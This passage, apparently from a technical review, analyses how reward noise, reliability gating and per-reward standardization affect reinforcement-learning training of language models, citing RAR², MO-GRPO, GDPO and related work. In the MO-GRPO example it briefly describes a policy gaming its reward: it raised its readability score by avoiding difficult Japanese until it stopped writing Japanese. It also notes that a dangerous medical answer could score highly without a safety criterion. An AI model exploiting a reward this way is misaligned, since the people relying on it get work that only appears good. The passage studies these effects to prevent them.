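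The policies trained on medical, financial, legal and other professional tasks. Across five test sets, the gate raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 30.6% with ungated rubrics to 33.7%, and that of a 30-billion-parameter model from 43.9% to 47.5%. The ungated runs also averaged five verdicts per criterion, so the gains don't come from asking the judge more often. The best alternative, the POW3R weighting method, averaged 32.1% with the smaller model and 45.6% with the larger one.

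Further runs with the smaller model varied the gate:

| Criteria in the reward | Average over five test sets |
|---|---|
| All | 30.6% |
| Gate at a probability of 0.40 | 31.0% |
| Gate at 0.55 | 33.7% |
| Gate at 0.70 | 30.1% |
| Keep if a simple estimate of ρ is at least one half | 33.2% |
| Random removal, at the same rate as the 0.55 gate | 27.3% |

The gate at 0.40 removed less than 2% of criteria and changed little. The gate at 0.70 removed between 12% and 26%, depending on the data, and eliminated the whole benefit. A developer who filtered for reliability more strictly than RAR² does would have ended up with a slightly worse model than one who ignored reliability. The simple estimate did nearly as well as the full model, so comparing stable differences with noise matters more than the statistical method used to do it.

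Random removal did badly, but the comparison exaggerates how much it matters to choose the right criteria. The random version removed the same criteria from a prompt throughout training, while the reliability gate chose again each time. In the earlier dropout experiments, which redrew the random selection at every step, removing about half the criteria did not lower the peak score. Some of the damage from random removal may therefore come from hiding a criterion permanently.

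All these scores come from the same AI judge that supplied the training reward, although the tests used the full rubrics. Blind comparisons by human experts provide stronger evidence. For the 4-billion-parameter policies, the experts preferred the gated policy's answer on 72 of 100 medical questions and the ungated policy's on 9. On finance and law questions, they preferred the gated policy's answer 79 times and the ungated policy's 18 times.

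*RAR²* also reports that the share of reward decisions matching expert labels rose from 72.2% to 95.9% on finance and law. The gate alone can't explain this rise, because it dropped about 15% of the decisions, while the share on which the judge and experts gave opposite verdicts fell by 26 percentage points. The two comparisons also differed in that experts could mark a criterion as inapplicable only when assessing the gated rewards.

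The gate measures reliability as one judge's consistency with itself, not agreement among people, so the result depends on which judge the developer uses. When three AI judges each graded the same 100 answers four times, GPT-6 Astra gave 76% of the answers the same total every time, Claude Opus 5 gave 62% and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash 40%. The same criterion could pass the gate with one judge and fail it with another, even though people's opinions of it had not changed. The gate was most useful with a weak judge. When the judge used little reasoning, the lead over POW3R grew to about 7% of POW3R's score in medicine and 12% in finance and law.

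A judge that always credits the same wrong answers passes the gate, so the method does not directly protect against the one-sided errors that do the most damage in training. A developer could instead collect the five verdicts from five different people, and ρ would then measure inter-rater reliability. But the gate would also remove criteria on which each person is consistent and people disagree because they want different things.

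### Putting every reward on the same scale

Developers often standardize each reward before adding them up so that a reward with a wide spread doesn't dominate the total, a reason unrelated to reliability. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation only after adding up the rewards. If two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the final update are therefore 0.20 and 0.98.

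In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) standardize each reward before adding them up, which raises the first correlation and lowers the second, both to 0.71. They trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, the readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The policy learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. With separate standardization, both scores rose slightly. An AI judge preferred the resulting translations over those of the starting model 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO.

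Standardization also helps when noise gives a reward a wide spread. In a simpler test, Ichihara and colleagues gave a policy three rewards for the same underlying quality, with noise whose standard deviations were 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while standardizing each reward separately let the policy learn all three.

Standardizing gives every dimension the same share of the budget. This improves on raw ratings, where noise gives the unreliable dimension the larger share. But if a developer has already shrunk the scores to allow for noise, standardizing undoes the shrinkage and moves the policy from the first row of the earlier table to the second. By the same derivation, a developer who standardizes should then multiply each dimension by √ρ, as Pan and colleagues' method does for equally uncertain answers.

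The downside in that table is small because the table assumes a fixed reliability. In practice, standardization divides each score by the standard deviation within a small group of answers, and sometimes those answers hardly differ. Suppose 16 answers are equally friendly, but the judge's noise gives their tone scores a standard deviation of 0.02, while their correctness scores have a standard deviation of 0.4. In a plain sum of the two scores, the tone noise accounts for about 0.25% of the variance. After separate standardization, it accounts for half.

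Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found this effect when dividing a single or combined reward:

- *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) trained a search model with a reward estimated by sampling. When all the answers in a group deserved the same reward, a variance of about 0.00001 grew to 1 after standardization, and training failed. Subtracting the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation fixed it.
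- *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when the reward came from a Bradley–Terry model. It made little difference when the reward was free of noise.
- *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the squared error of the standardized update has a minimum that grows as the reward's variance shrinks. If the variance falls to a quarter and nothing else changes, this minimum quadruples.

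With several rewards, dilution is a problem as well as noise. *GDPO* (2026) standardizes each reward separately, then standardizes the total across the whole batch, to preserve distinctions between answers that a plain sum can blur. But *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, records four failed attempts to use versions of this method. The first used five rewards and failed because the others diluted the signal from correctness. If the five were independent, correctness would have contributed only a fifth of the variance in the update. Of the later attempts, one was unstable, one ran out of memory without learning anything, and one learned nothing in about 250 steps. These are brief notes about one team's system, and only the first attempt is a plain test of separate standardization. The team advises counting the other rewards only once an answer is correct.

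*CorrGRPO* (2026) keeps the ordinary sum of rewards and changes only its divisor, replacing the covariances between rewards with their correlations. In the paper's example, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the usual divisor before the square root is taken. Using correlations stops that reward from setting the size of every update, but the rewards keep their relative influence within a group, so a noisy reward with a wide spread can still dominate.

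Standardization doesn't recover a signal that errors have weakened, either. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that random errors in pass-or-fail rewards shrink the gap between right and wrong answers and distort the standard deviation. If a judge reverses 20% of its verdicts, the gap falls to 60% of its true size. When half the answers are right, the standard deviation stays the same, so the standardized gap also falls to 60%. When only a tenth are right, false passes raise the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.44, and the standardized gap falls to 41%. The same error rate slows learning most on the hard questions. Correcting for both effects raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code.

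### Rare but vital criteria

A criterion can be both hard to judge and too important to drop. For example, a judge might check each of 16 medical answers five times for whether it "tells the user to seek emergency care". Ten answers pass all five times, five pass four times because the judge made one mistake on each, and one dangerous answer passes only twice. The simple estimate in *RAR²* gives this criterion a reliability of 0.39, so a gate at 0.5 would drop it. Yet the criterion ranks the dangerous answer last by a wide margin. Without it, that answer could earn the highest reward in the group for being thorough and clear.

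The criterion's reliability is low partly because nearly all the answers are good. The true threshold for ρ doesn't depend on how often answers pass, so the gate keeps a criterion that catches rare failures as long as the judge is consistent about them. But when failures are rare, a few stray verdicts can obscure them. A criterion can be important even when its reliability is low, because reliability measures how well it explains differences within a group and not what happens to the user when an answer fails.

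RAR² therefore always keeps criteria whose weight is 8 or more, whether they reward or penalize. It keeps every criterion if fewer than three answers have complete verdicts, or if the gate would otherwise leave no positively weighted criterion. It also keeps any criterion for which the verdicts provide too little evidence. The paper doesn't report how much these rules contribute to its results, so they may explain some of the gap between the reliability gate and random removal.

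The weight threshold protects only the criteria that the rubric's writer thought to weight heavily, so a vital criterion with a weight of 7 gets no protection. It also leaves the noise in the criteria that influence the reward most. Collecting more verdicts would reduce that noise. In the emergency example, 20 verdicts per answer would raise the estimated reliability from 0.39 to 0.72, and a developer could collect that many if only a few criteria needed them.

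Yu and colleagues protect essential criteria more strictly. In their method for questions about images, an answer gets no reward if it scores below one half on any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two or more essential criteria. Easy points on the additional criteria therefore can't make up for a dangerous omission, whereas in a weighted sum they could.

The same rule makes errors on essential criteria much more harmful. If a judge wrongly fails good answers 10% of the time on each of five essential criteria, and its errors are independent, 41% of perfect answers lose their whole reward. Yu and colleagues reduce this risk by using exact checks wherever they can. They also stretch each criterion's scores within a group to make small differences count. If the scores on a criterion run from 0.91 to 0.99, the lowest becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1, and an answer with the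 lowest score on two essential criteria gets no reward. Stretching may be reasonable when the score is an exact count of errors in a transcribed document. For a criterion such as tone, where a difference of 0.08 may be noise, it would turn the judge's inconsistency into a difference between full reward and none.
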